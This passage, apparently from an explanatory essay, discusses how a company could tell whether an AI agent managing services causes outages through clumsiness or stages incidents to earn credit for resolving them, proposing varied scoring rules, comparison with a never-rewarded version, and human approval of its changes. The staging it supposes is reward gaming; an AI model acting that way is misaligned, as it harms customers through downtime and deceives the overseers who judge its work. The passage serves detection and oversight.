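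To distinguish clumsiness from staging, the company could vary the scoring rule, as in the experiment proposed earlier. It would score the agent on incidents resolved for a random half of its 100 services and on customers' downtime for the rest. If the agent no longer learns from its score, the rule can affect its behavior only if the agent knows it, so the agent's instructions would have to state the rule. An agent that learned during training to stage incidents might do so under both rules, and would then look clumsy. To detect this, the company would have to compare the agent with a version that had never received credit for resolved incidents.

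The company can protect its customers before it determines the agent's motive. If the replays show that the agent's changes are causing outages, engineers can start requiring approval that same day for every change it makes, then lift the requirement later if they find and correct the cause.
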